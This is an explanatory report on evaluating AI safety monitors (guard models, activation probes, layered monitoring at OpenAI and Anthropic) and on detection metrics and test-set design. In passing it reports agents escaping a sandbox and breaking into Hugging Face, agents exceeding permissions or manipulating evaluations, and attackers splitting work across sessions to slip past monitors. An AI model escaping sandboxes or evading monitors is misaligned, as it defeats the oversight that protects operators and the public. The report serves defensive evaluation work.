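# Evaluating the detection performance of AI monitors that cover many harm types

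## What a multi-purpose monitor does and how its errors are counted

An AI monitor is a system that watches another AI system in use and flags suspected harm. It reads users' requests, the watched system's answers and actions, and in some designs the numerical activity inside the model. A multi-purpose monitor covers many unrelated kinds of harm from the same signals. The same monitor may have to detect a teenager writing about suicide, a fraud ring drafting phishing letters, a request for help with a nerve agent, and a coding agent exceeding the permissions its user gave it. Developers run monitors because training a model to refuse harmful requests does not reliably stop determined users. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason Google DeepMind added monitoring to its Gemini models.

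Evaluating a monitor means measuring what share of real cases it flags, what share of its flags are correct, and how early it raises them. Most of these measures are simple fractions long used in medical testing, but it is hard to tell what an evaluator counted to calculate them.

### What goes in and what comes out

Monitors differ in what they read. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, the Google DeepMind monitor reads only the user's input, while a comparable system at Anthropic reads both the input and the answer. An input-only monitor cannot detect a harm that appears only in the answer. For agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, the monitored record also includes tool calls, the model's written reasoning and sometimes network logs.

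Some monitors give each item a single score for "harmful", while others give one score per harm type. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) scores each action of a coding agent against 23 prohibitions and treats a score of 0.5 or more as a flag. A single score is simpler to run, but neither a reviewer nor an evaluator can tell from the flag alone which harm type the item was flagged for, so the reviewer does not know whether to send it to a crisis counsellor or a security engineer.

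After a flag, software may block the reply, pause the conversation, open a ticket, or page an engineer at night. The acceptable number of false alarms differs greatly between these responses, so the same monitor can be good enough for one and useless for another.

### Guard models, probes and reviewers

A guard model is a language model trained or prompted to label text as safe or harmful. Well-known examples are Meta's Llama Guard and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. Guard models work on any text, but each one is a second model to run. Kramár and colleagues note that checking every interaction with a comparably capable model could double the cost of the service.

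An activation probe avoids most of that cost. As a language model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers (a vector of activations) for every token, that is, every word or piece of a word. The probe is a small classifier trained on those vectors. In the simplest version, the linear probe, the score of a text with *n* tokens is

score = (1/*n*) × (*w*·*x*₁ + *w*·*x*₂ + … + *w*·*x*ₙ),

where *x*ⱼ is the activation vector at token *j* and *w* is a vector of weights learned from labelled examples. A further function squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The watched model has computed the activations anyway, so the only extra work is this small sum. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026), citing earlier work, puts the saving over a separate model-based monitor at roughly six orders of magnitude.

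When a probe averages over tokens, a few harmful lines in a very long document hardly change the average. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones. Some of their replacements use the highest-scoring token or stretch of tokens instead of the average.

A model-based reviewer is a general language model instructed to read a transcript and judge it. AI companies use these reviewers mainly on their own internal agents. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes the usual arrangement, in which separate models review transcripts and people then judge what the models flag.

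Developers increasingly combine these tools into a layered monitor. The one in the Google DeepMind study uses two thresholds on the probe's score. It passes items that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model to decide. This combination missed fewer attacks than the language model alone while calling it on less than 10% of items, although the error bars were wide.

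### OpenAI's layered monitor

The fullest public example is OpenAI's system, which the company described in a post on 29 October 2026. That July, its agents had escaped a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) during a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes the system's layers as follows.

- Layer 0 consists of activation probes, set to catch as much as possible at the price of false alarms. A random 5% of what they pass goes on to the next layer anyway.
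- Layer 1 is a reviewer model. It reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use, and looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations.
- Layer 2 is an investigating agent that can go back through the transcripts and run code in isolation to examine evidence. One version looks for security incidents that need intervention, another for misbehaviour worth studying.
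- Layer 3, for sensitive workloads, compares the transcript with network logs, system telemetry and past incidents, and decides whether to alert a person.

High-priority alerts typically reach staff within 15 minutes, and some critical ones pause the workload automatically. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which describes the system as of August, puts the overhead of the monitoring layers at roughly 20% of the monitored inference compute (the computation used to run models).

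The largest reinforcement learning runs (training by trial and reward) and the internal traffic of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, skip the probes and start at Layer 1. A recall figure for the probes would therefore not cover those two workloads, which are among the riskier ones. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language article on the same post, reports that false alarms keep OpenAI from paging people around the clock for every workload. Only frontier training can page a responder at any hour. Most other traffic is covered during office hours, and paging is off for internal Codex traffic. The version for outside customers can pause a conversation and notify the customer, but it does not routinely send cases to OpenAI's reviewers.

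Diario TI points out that OpenAI published a replay of the July incident but no numerical detection rates. The architecture is therefore much better documented than its performance.

### Reading across requests

Some misuse can't be seen in any single request. Someone with a stolen access key may send requests that each look ordinary, and an attacker can split an operation among many sessions. Anthropic built Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a monitoring service for business customers, to address this problem. The service opened in public beta on 23 November 2026. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes automated analysis of a "rolling window" of traffic for signs of leaked credentials and of cyber or biological weapons work. The beta also looks for agents that act beyond their users' intentions, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants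 to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026). Anthropic has not disclosed how long the window is. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) singles out this omission because an attacker could hide by spacing activity out.

When the service finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case", a record with the harm category, the case status and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts, but without the prompts and answers themselves. Abdullahi's *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* reports that the customer's security team then has seven days to review the transcripts and respond. The service flags patterns across requests, so measuring recall per message would make little sense. Because no Anthropic employee reads the content, the company depends on its customers to learn which flags were right.

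### Testing the monitor and testing the model

A test of the watched model measures whether it will do something harmful, while a test of the monitor measures whether it flags something harmful when it is present. People often confuse the two, partly because both tests use the same collections of harmful prompts. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, began an assessment inside OpenAI in November 2026. In an announcement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo proposes to assess whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and, separately, whether the safeguards would detect it.

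Even a test of the model usually includes a small monitor. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) measures how often attackers can get models to answer requests they would normally refuse, and an automated evaluator decides which attempts succeeded. The study counts the evaluator's errors by comparing its decisions with human labels on 600 responses.

A monitor's detection rate also depends on the model it watches. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study of how well a monitor can judge models from their reasoning and behaviour, found that some models were easier to monitor than others, and that longer written reasoning was generally easier to monitor. The detection rate therefore needs to be measured again for each new version of the watched model.

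### The two-by-two table

Suppose a monitor reads 1,000 conversations, and careful labelling afterwards shows that 20 of them were true cases of harm.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True case | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

Four measures come straight out of the table:

- Recall is the share of true cases that the monitor flagged: 16/20 = 80%. The missing 20% is the false-negative rate.
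- Precision is the share of flags that are true cases: 16/65, or about 25%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the monitor flagged: 49/980 = 5%.
- Prevalence is the share of all items that are true cases: 20/1,000 = 2%.

The same 49 mistakes produce both the 5% false-positive rate and the 25% precision. They are 5% of the harmless conversations but about 75% of the flags, because there are far fewer flags than harmless conversations. Overall accuracy, the share of all items that the monitor got right, is 947/1,000 or 94.7%. It is nearly useless here because a monitor that never flags anything would score 98%.

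Precision depends on how rare the harm is. With recall *r*, false-positive rate *f* and prevalence *p*,

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

If the same monitor runs on a service where the same 20 cases sit among 10,000 conversations, recall stays at 80% and the false-positive rate at 5%, but there are now 499 false alarms for the 16 correct flags, and precision drops to about 3%. Precision was similarly sensitive in a test from *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which presents a compact guard model. Only 6.5% of the 945 responses in that test were harmful, and fifteen extra false alarms and one extra miss lowered precision from 0.689 to 0.568. The counts that fit those figures are 51 correct out of 74 flags, then 50 out of 88. The false-positive rate would have risen from about 2.6% to 4.3%, which looks like a much smaller change.

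Some studies combine two measures into one score. The F1 score, which *TRACE* (2026) uses to grade guard models, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It is 0.38 in the table and falls to 0.06 with the rarer harm. Youden's J is recall minus the false-positive rate, and it is 0.75 in both settings. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* prefers J because it does not depend directly on prevalence. This makes J convenient for comparing monitors across test sets, but a poor guide to how much of reviewers' time will go to false alarms. A test set made up only of attacks can measure only recall, not F1 or J, because it has no harmless items that could trigger false alarms.

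### Thresholds, the ROC curve and AUROC

The table describes a monitor at one threshold, the score above which it flags an item. Lowering the threshold can raise both recall and the false-positive rate, but never lowers either. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) shows how steep this trade-off can be. The study set a guard model's threshold so that it flagged a chosen share of WildChat, a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations, and then measured recall on 105 harmful requests that the monitored model had answered. It repeated this for fine-tuned versions of the guard, one of which appears below. The last column gives that version's false alarms on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

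| False-positive rate on WildChat | Recall, original guard | Recall, fine-tuned guard | False-positive rate on XSTest, fine-tuned guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 47% | 0.3% |
| 0.5% | 8% | 81% | 5.8% |
| 1% | 24% | 89% | 9.4% |
| 2% | 45% | 95% | 16.3% |
| 5% | 62% | 96% | 32.7% |
| 10% | 68% | 98% | 46.1% |

The original guard's recall can be anywhere between 0 and 68% depending on the setting, so a recall figure means little without the false-positive rate. The false-positive rate in turn depends on which harmless items the evaluator chose, as the last column shows. The fine-tuned guard flags one in six of the awkward prompts at the setting that flags 2% of ordinary chat.

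Plotting recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under it, AUROC, equals the chance that a randomly chosen case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless item, with ties counting half. Suppose three cases score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and four harmless items score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The first case scores higher than all four harmless items, the second higher than three and the third higher than two. The case therefore scores higher in 9 of the 12 pairs, so AUROC is 0.75. A monitor that assigns scores at random has an AUROC of about 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1.

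AUROC is attractive because it needs no threshold, but that is also its main defect. It gives weight to parts of the curve where nobody would run the monitor, such as where it flags a third of all harmless traffic. *Prompted to Discriminate* found that overall ranking and performance at low false-positive rates can respond differently to a change in prompt. Adding an instruction to classify the input improved a probe's ranking of malicious over harmless requests, even when the instruction named no criterion. Naming the real criterion brought a further gain at low false-positive rates, where a deployed monitor has to work.

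### What "detects 95%" leaves open

The fine-tuned guard in the table above reaches 95% recall at a false-positive rate of 2%. On a service with a million harmless conversations a day, it would wrongly flag 20,000 of them.

The figure also doesn't show how detection varies by harm type. *BELLS-O* (2026), a benchmark that tests monitors, reports detection separately for ten harm categories. Llama Guard 4's detection rate ranges from 43% in its weakest category to 96% for harm to minors. A pooled rate depends on the mix of cases in the test set. If the set has 950 fraud cases and 50 weapons cases, a monitor that catches all of the fraud cases and none of the weapons cases has a detection rate of 95%.

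Recall also depends on the unit counted. If an abusive account sends twenty harmful messages and the monitor flags one, recall is 5% by message and 100% by account. A similar issue arises when a single action breaks several rules. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* counts such an action as caught if at least one of the scores reaches 0.5.

Recall also doesn't measure how early a monitor raises a flag. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reported that the monitor OpenAI used on its internal coding agents in March 2026 reviewed sessions after they had ended. A flag raised at that point adds as much to recall as one raised at the agent's first forbidden step, even though the agent has already finished what it was doing.

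## Deciding what counts as a case and building the test set

The evaluator has to decide which harms to count, what makes up one case and who settles doubtful cases before filling in a two-by-two table. These decisions can change the reported recall as much as switching monitors would.

### Listing the harm types

There is no standard list of harm types. *BELLS-O* uses 11: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyber offences; harm to minors; harmful manipulation; hate speech; illegal activities; physical harm; privacy; self-harm; sexual content; and "integrity and quality", which covers cheating, plagiarism and spam. *GUARDSET-X* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extracted over 400 risk categories and 1,000 rules from more than 150 written policies in fields such as finance, law and human resources. The longer list lets an evaluator identify the exact rule that a monitor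 fails to enforce, but 100 test items for each of 400 categories would mean 40,000 harmful items.

If the list of harms used to build a test set leaves one out, the evaluation can't show whether a monitor misses it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI names four systemic risks, and BELLS-O covers three of them. It leaves out loss of control and tests no agents, so its results don't show how well a monitor catches a coding agent that exceeds its permissions. BELLS-O also rejected some earlier lists because they split cyber attacks into several entries but grouped assault, drug offences and harassment into one. An average over the types on such a list counts cyber attacks several times.

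Harm types also overlap. In BELLS-O, scams and phishing belong to harmful manipulation, financial crimes to illegal activities, and credential fraud to integrity and quality. A phishing email that delivers malware is also a cyber offence. Evaluators can merge types that overlap. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) combined nine public datasets and reduced their categories to 19 and then to 15, partly by merging types that often occurred together, such as hate speech and discrimination. Merging avoids arguments about where one type ends and another begins, but if a monitor catches slurs and misses discriminatory hiring advice, the merged type's middling score hides the difference. Evaluators can avoid this by keeping the types separate and giving an item several labels. The phishing email then counts once under each type that applies and once in the overall total, so the counts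 by type add up to more than the total.

Categories with the same name can cover different things. Kang and colleagues point out that a privacy violation on social media is quite different from one in a personnel department. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* found that translating the old datasets' labels into its new list of categories added mismatches and noise, so it relabelled the whole collection.

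Test cases need a severity label as well as a harm type, because one type can include cases of very different severity. The self-harm type in BELLS-O, for example, covers both the promotion of eating disorders and instructions for suicide. *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) asked annotators to grade responses on a scale where 5 or 6 meant ambiguous or partial help and 9 or 10 meant direct, detailed and usable help. With grades like these, an evaluator can report recall on the worst cases separately.

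### What counts as a catch

Suppose a test contains 100 self-harm cases. The monitor flags 60 of them as self-harm and 30 as violence, and misses 10. Recall is 90% if any flag counts and 60% if only a flag of the right type counts. The 90% figure is relevant if every flag blocks the reply. The 60% figure is relevant if each type of flag goes to a different team, because 30 self-harm cases then go to the queue for violent threats, where they also lower precision.

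*BELLS-O* uses only a harmful-or-harmless verdict from each monitor, so its detection rates by harm type count any flag as a detection. If a monitor also names the harm type, an evaluator can report both the share of cases flagged at all and the share flagged as the correct type, with no extra work.

A model used as a monitor sometimes gives no verdict. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b gave no readable answer on about 20% of the BELLS-O inputs, mostly because it wrote a refusal instead of a label. BELLS-O excludes such items and calculates the rates from the rest, but deployed software still has to handle them. If it lets unanswered items through, the harmful ones count as misses. If it blocks them, the harmful ones count as catches and the harmless ones as false alarms. An evaluator who wants a figure for a particular deployment should score unanswered items according to how that deployment handles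 them.

### One message, one account, one incident

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on operations the company had disrupted, describes weapons cases that are hard to count message by message. A cell in Yemen that was developing guidance software for rockets split its work across sessions so that no single session revealed the purpose. A procurement manager in Moscow used quote requests and supplier searches that "seem individually mundane" to look for goods with military uses. An annotator who saw these messages one at a time would label most of them harmless.

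Counting accounts also has problems, because one group may use several accounts and one account may serve many people. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a group of Russian freelancers building an autonomous drone swarm, but eight of the accounts had been used only for ordinary work. In another case, a single account was a reseller's relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom had used it to draft a grant application on orthopoxviruses, the genus that includes the smallpox virus.

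Recall can vary widely with the unit counted as a case. Suppose that one month's traffic contains ten fraud operations, which used 16 accounts, 40 conversations and 200 harmful messages. The monitor flags 24 of these messages, spread over 18 conversations, 12 accounts and nine operations.

| Unit of analysis | Cases | Cases with at least one flag | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message | 200 | 24 | 12% |
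| Conversation | 40 | 18 | 45% |
| Account | 16 | 12 | 75% |
| Incident (the whole operation) | 10 | 9 | 90% |

If a flag only blocks the flagged message, 176 of the 200 harmful messages got through and 12% is the figure to report. If a flag leads an investigator to the whole operation, 90% is more accurate. Anthropic took the second approach in its weapons cases and banned every account it could link to the people involved.

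Recall can also be higher by message than by incident. If one careless operation produced 150 of the 200 messages and the monitor flagged those 150 and no others, recall would be 75% by message and 10% by incident.

Evaluators need test items that are whole incidents, because recall by incident can't be calculated from recall by message alone. If a monitor had 12% recall per message and each detection were independent, it would have a 92% chance of flagging at least one message in a 20-message incident (1 − 0.88²⁰). But detections within an incident aren't independent, because a disguise that gets one message past the monitor will probably get others past it too.

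False alarms add up in the same way. Suppose an ordinary account sends 1,000 messages a month and the monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless messages. If the errors were independent, 63% of ordinary accounts would have at least one false flag in a given month. The real share would be lower because errors cluster in certain accounts, such as a crime novelist's. Still, an evaluator who reports recall by account has to report the false-positive rate by account as well, or require more than one flag before treating an account as caught.

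Companies mostly publish counts of accounts. Anthropic (2026) reports on its Transparency Hub that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. Readers can't calculate recall from this number, because nobody knows how many harmful accounts stayed open. The number isn't a count of harm cases either, because Anthropic can also ban accounts for breaking its terms of service or for using Claude from an unsupported region.

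### Who decides the labels

Annotators need a written policy, but they disagree even when they have one. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, by Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), separates three causes of disagreement. The first is that some annotators misunderstand the task. Many datasets give a single label to a prompt and its answer, so annotators may choose either label for a harmful question with a harmless answer. The second is that the policy is sometimes vague. A ban on "offensive language", for example, leaves open whether a teacher may quote it. The third is that some annotators understand both the task and the policy but have different views of what is harmful. Better training can fix the first problem and better wording the second, but the third requires deciding whose view counts. A majority vote, the usual way to settle disagreements, produces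 a label in each case without showing the cause.

Researchers usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, had people relabel difficult prompts from WildGuardMix, a public safety dataset. A classifier had given each of these prompts a probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.55 between the annotators. For comparison, two annotators who agree on 80% of items, where chance would give 50%, have a kappa of 0.6. The new labels matched the original ones for only 72% of the prompts, and the mismatches were concentrated among prompts that the original dataset marks as adversarial. Agreement over the whole dataset is probably much better,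 because these were the hard cases, but a good monitor and a mediocre one are also most likely to differ on hard cases.

Wrong labels can reverse the ranking of two monitors. Suppose 10 of 100 items labeled "harmful" are actually harmless. A perfect monitor flags only the other 90, so its measured recall is 90%, while a monitor that flags everything gets 100%.

*GLiGuard* (2026), a study of a compact guard model, reports that in a manual check of some of the model's errors, a substantial share came from ambiguous or arguably incorrect labels. That is plausible, but checking only the errors is a biased way to clean a test set, because corrections can only raise the model's score and wrong labels that agree with the model stay in place. A fairer check is to have people relabel a random sample of all items without seeing the monitor's verdicts.

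Because human labelling is slow, many datasets now rely on language models for labels. *Omni-UBench* (2026) used four models to relabel its items under a written policy. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, three models labelled each item, and a label stood only if all three agreed on both the harm and its category. They agreed on 20,133 items, and the disputed ones went to human annotators. Sending disputed items to people is better than dropping them, since a test set made up only of unanimous items would be too easy. Unanimous labels can still be wrong, however, and a monitor from the same model family as one of the labelling models may make the same mistakes and have them scored as correct.

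Ferrao and colleagues tested a model judge on whether machine-written descriptions of a user's intent were faithful to human-written ones. The judge agreed with a domain expert on 74 of 100 items, while a second human agreed with the expert on 80. A judge like this is usable if the evaluator also has enough human labels to estimate its error rates and correct for them.

Some items remain borderline no matter how good the policy is. *DT-Guard* (2026), which trains a guard model, keeps "borderline" as a third label. Qwen3Guard can similarly answer "controversial", which *BELLS-O* counts as harmful when it runs that model in strict mode. *BELLS-O* itself includes no borderline items, so its false-positive rates apply only to clearly harmless requests. It expects that adding borderline items would raise those rates.

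### When harm depends on who is asking

Some requests can't be labelled from their text alone. The Anthropic threat report describes five biology cases, all involving working scientists, and the company does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm. One researcher built an atlas of venom peptides and a system for optimising them. The stated aim was new painkillers and other drugs, but the atlas also covered molecules that act on paralytic targets. Another redesigned toxins for a national research programme and told Claude, Anthropic's model, to keep the descriptions in progress reports vague.

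Anthropic's biology classifier let most of this work through, which was correct under the classifier's policy. The company had designed it to keep novices away from information about known biological weapons with potentially catastrophic impact, and these users were experts working on new compounds that could become either medicines or poisons. But if labelers also consider the state sponsor, the concealed location and the request for vagueness, at least the toxin project starts to look like a miss. The bans don't show which label is right, because Anthropic closed both accounts for breaking its regional rules.

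Knowing who is asking doesn't settle whether something counts as a case either. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It opened one of its investigations because of the combination of a grant application for making the chikungunya virus more transmissible and a plan to do the work at a military institute.

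An evaluator can give each item two labels, one based on the text alone and one based on everything investigators know. The first label is the fair one for testing a monitor that reads only text. Such a monitor cannot detect cases that are harmful only by the second label, and counting them shows how many are left for account checks and investigators to find.

Anthropic also observes that openly stated bad intent is often a sign of an unsophisticated actor. This is a problem for test sets because prompts with obvious intent are easier to label. BELLS-O included harmful prompts only if their intent was clear, so its labels are fairly reliable, but it has few of the requests a careful attacker would send.

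### How BELLS-O was built

The main *BELLS-O* test set has 1,400 inputs: 100 for each of the 11 harm types and 300 harmless ones. For nine of the harm types, the researchers wrote 30 prompts themselves, took 40 from existing datasets and generated 30 with a language model. For ethical reasons, they wrote no prompts about harm to minors, so that type has 30 existing and 70 synthetic prompts. Existing datasets had too few suitable prompts for the integrity and quality type, so it has 30 written, 30 existing and 40 synthetic prompts.

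An uncensored version of a Mistral model generated the synthetic prompts. The model sorted example prompts into subtypes and wrote new ones in batches of 15, with a list of its earlier prompts supplied each time to avoid repetition. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 then picked the best 40 of about 60 for each type, and the authors chose 30 of those by hand. The pools were larger for the two exceptions. Two authors approved every input in the finished set and discussed their disagreements, but did not measure how often they disagreed. The prompts are almost all in English, and most are short and direct.

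Results differ by source, as these detection rates show:

| Monitor | Hand-written | Existing datasets | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B (strict) | 91.0% | 97.9% | 94.7% |
| Ministral 3B | 89.7% | 92.3% | 96.1% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 62.0% | 76.8% | 80.6% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 52.0% | 80.6% | 73.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.9% | 69.2% | 77.4% |

All 24 monitors in the full comparison caught a smaller share of the hand-written prompts than of the prompts from existing datasets, though for one the difference was only 0.1 points. Some monitors may have been trained on the public datasets or on similar text, but BELLS-O does not test this explanation. The two sets of prompts also differ in their mix of harm types, but only 30 of the 420 existing prompts concern minors, far too few to explain Llama Guard 4's gap of almost 29 points.

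### The generator's fingerprint

In the first run of BELLS-O, Ministral 3B, a small Mistral model, caught about 97% of the harmful prompts and won by a wide margin. Because a Mistral model had written the synthetic prompts, the authors suspected a fingerprint, meaning statistical habits in the generated text that a related model can pick up.

To undo the Mistral style, they had the Mistral model paraphrase about 7,000 prompts written by people, then trained another model to turn the paraphrases back into something like the originals. They ran all 380 synthetic prompts through this second model. Ministral's detection rate fell to about 94%, and no other monitor's rate changed much.

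Only 380 of the 1,100 harmful prompts had been rewritten, so Ministral's overall fall of three points, or about 33 prompts, means it lost roughly nine points on the rewritten ones. A fully synthetic test set could inflate the whole score by that much.

The evidence comes from one monitor in one run, made with an earlier version of the evaluation setup. Other monitors' results hardly changed, which counts against the simplest alternative explanation, that rewriting had just made the prompts harder. In the final test set, models from the Mistral family show no special advantage on synthetic prompts, but the margin of error on each gap is about three to six points, so a small advantage could remain undetected. BELLS-O also has a set of harmful answers, all of them synthetic. It has no human-written answers to compare them with, and it assumes that paraphrasing worked.

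The model that selects the prompts may also affect the scores. Claude Haiku 4.5, which had filtered the synthetic prompts, did 19.6 points better on them than on the other prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did 12.2 points better, the two largest gaps among the 24 monitors. The authors can't rule out that Haiku favoured prompts that Claude models find easy. But OpenAI's moderation service had a gap of 9.9 points even though it played no part in making the prompts, so selection by Haiku is unlikely to be the full explanation. It is safest not to test any model that writes, filters, paraphrases or labels test items, and to publish results by source so that readers can look for such gaps.

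### Expert testers and past incidents

Expert testers, often called red-teamers, try to get harmful work past a monitor and change their approach when they fail. They find weaknesses that any fixed list of prompts would miss. But records of only their successful attempts make a poor test set for comparing monitors. The monitor they attacked has a recall of zero on those attempts by construction, so any other monitor will look better. Similarly, BELLS-O excludes automatically optimised attack prompts because they are tied to the model they were developed against.

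Past incidents are the most realistic source of test cases. Anthropic, for example, summarised the activity of each of 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It had found these accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigations. Operations that escaped both methods are missing, so a monitor tested on accounts that it helped to find will seem to have excellent recall. Published case studies are selected even more strongly. Anthropic says that the ones in its September report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it has seen.

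### Harmless items, easy and hard

The 300 harmless prompts in *BELLS-O* are everyday requests that are easy to recognize as harmless, and most monitors rarely flag them. GPT-5.2 flagged 0.3% of them and Ministral 3B flagged 1.7%. A second part of the benchmark includes harmless requests disguised with techniques that attackers use, such as role-play or encoded text. On these, the false-positive rates were 15.9% for GPT-5.2 and 29.3% for Ministral 3B.

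The second pair of figures depends on how harmless requests presented in a suspicious form are labelled. BELLS-O labels them harmless because it tests for harmful intent, but a security team that wants to know who is probing its defences might want them flagged. Lakera Guard, a commercial detector, flagged 81.9% of these prompts, and at least part of that rate comes from a disagreement about what the detector is for.

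Harmless items can also share a subject with harmful ones. Kang and colleagues had a model rewrite harmful examples to comply with the rule while keeping the same topic. *GLiGuard* lists figurative uses of expressions such as "punish" and "burn it down" among the triggers of false alarms. The test set for a multi-purpose monitor needs harmless look-alikes for each harm type. For self-harm, one could be a nurse's question about lethal doses, and for fraud, a bank trainer's sample phishing email.

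Evaluators should report results for easy and hard items separately. Suppose a monitor flags 2 of 200 harmless everyday prompts and 30 of 100 harmless look-alikes. The pooled false-positive rate of 10.7% doesn't describe any real service, because the evaluator chose the two-to-one mix. The look-alikes show what kind of mistake the monitor makes. To predict the number of false alarms, an evaluator needs a random sample of harmless items from the traffic the monitor will watch.

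### How many items are enough

Suppose a monitor catches 95 of 100 test cases. Another 100 cases of the same kind might well have given 92 or 98, so the result needs an interval. BELLS-O uses the Wilson interval. For an observed share *p* among *n* items, its two ends are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With *p* = 0.95 and *n* = 100, this comes to (0.969 ± 0.047)/1.038, or about 89% to 98%. The simpler textbook formula, *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), breaks down near 0 and 100%. For a monitor that catches all 100 cases it gives an interval from 100% to 100%, while the Wilson interval runs from 96% to 100%.

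Halving the width of a confidence interval takes about four times as many cases. If a monitor catches 380 of 400 cases, the interval runs from roughly 92% to 97%, and a test set with 400 cases for each of 11 harm types needs 4,400 in total. BELLS-O has 100 cases per type, which is enough to measure an overall rate to within about one and a half percentage points either way for the best monitors, but a rate for a single harm type only to within four or five points at best.

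By the rule of three, if an event doesn't occur in *n* independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. This is because a rate *q* produces no events in *n* trials with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *q* is about 3/*n*. A monitor with no false alarms on 300 harmless prompts may therefore have a true false-positive rate as high as 1%. (BELLS-O gives 1.3% because the Wilson interval is two-sided and so a little stricter.) On a service with 10 million harmless items, a 1% rate would produce 100,000 false flags. To show that the rate is below 0.01%, or 1,000 false flags on the same service, an evaluator needs about 30,000 harmless items without a false alarm.

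The same rule applies to misses. If only 20 realistic cases of a rare and severe harm are available and the monitor catches all of them, it might still miss about 14% of such cases.

All of this assumes that the items are independent, but variations on one request are not independent. One of the jailbreak sets in BELLS-O has 9,069 prompts, all derived from ten harmful requests and one harmless one. BELLS-O estimates a design effect of about 53 for the harmful prompts, which means that 53 of them carry about as much information as one independent prompt. The set's more than 8,000 harmful prompts are therefore equivalent to only about 150 independent ones. Running the same prompts again helps even less. When BELLS-O repeated its main test five times, the results barely changed, so almost all the remaining uncertainty came from the choice of prompts.

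Two monitors tested on the same items should be compared with a paired test, which uses only the items where they disagree. In BELLS-O, Qwen3Guard 8B caught 29 harmful prompts that IBM's Granite Guardian missed, and missed nine that Granite Guardian caught. This lead of 1.8 points was statistically significant. Qwen3Guard's lead over Ministral 3B was slightly larger, at 1.9 points, but was not significant after correction for testing ten pairs of monitors. Those two disagreed far more often (Qwen3Guard alone caught 46 prompts and Ministral alone caught 25), so chance could more easily have produced the difference.

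## Measuring recall for each harm type, and why one overall rate misleads

When a test set covers several harm types, the overall recall is a weighted average of the recalls for the separate types:

*R* = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*r*ₖ,

where *r*ᵢ is the recall on harm type *i* and *w*ᵢ is that type's share of all the cases in the test. The recalls depend on the monitor, but the weights depend on whoever assembled the test set. Two evaluators can therefore test the same monitor, label every item correctly and still report very different overall rates.

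### How the mix of cases picks the winner

Suppose monitor A catches 95% of fraud and 40% of attempts to misuse biology, while monitor B catches 80% and 90%.

| Fraud cases to biological cases | Overall recall, A | Overall recall, B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 67.5% | 85.0% |
| 10 to 3 | 82.3% | 82.3% |
| 99 to 1 | 94.5% | 80.1% |

B's overall recall is much higher than A's on the balanced test but much lower on the lopsided one. Both results are correct. If live traffic has 99 fraud cases for each biological one, A misses 555 of every 10,000 cases and B misses 1,990. But 60 of A's misses are biological, compared with 10 of B's. Anyone who picks A for its overall recall accepts 50 more missed biological cases in return for 1,485 fewer missed fraud cases, and so treats the two kinds of miss as equally bad.

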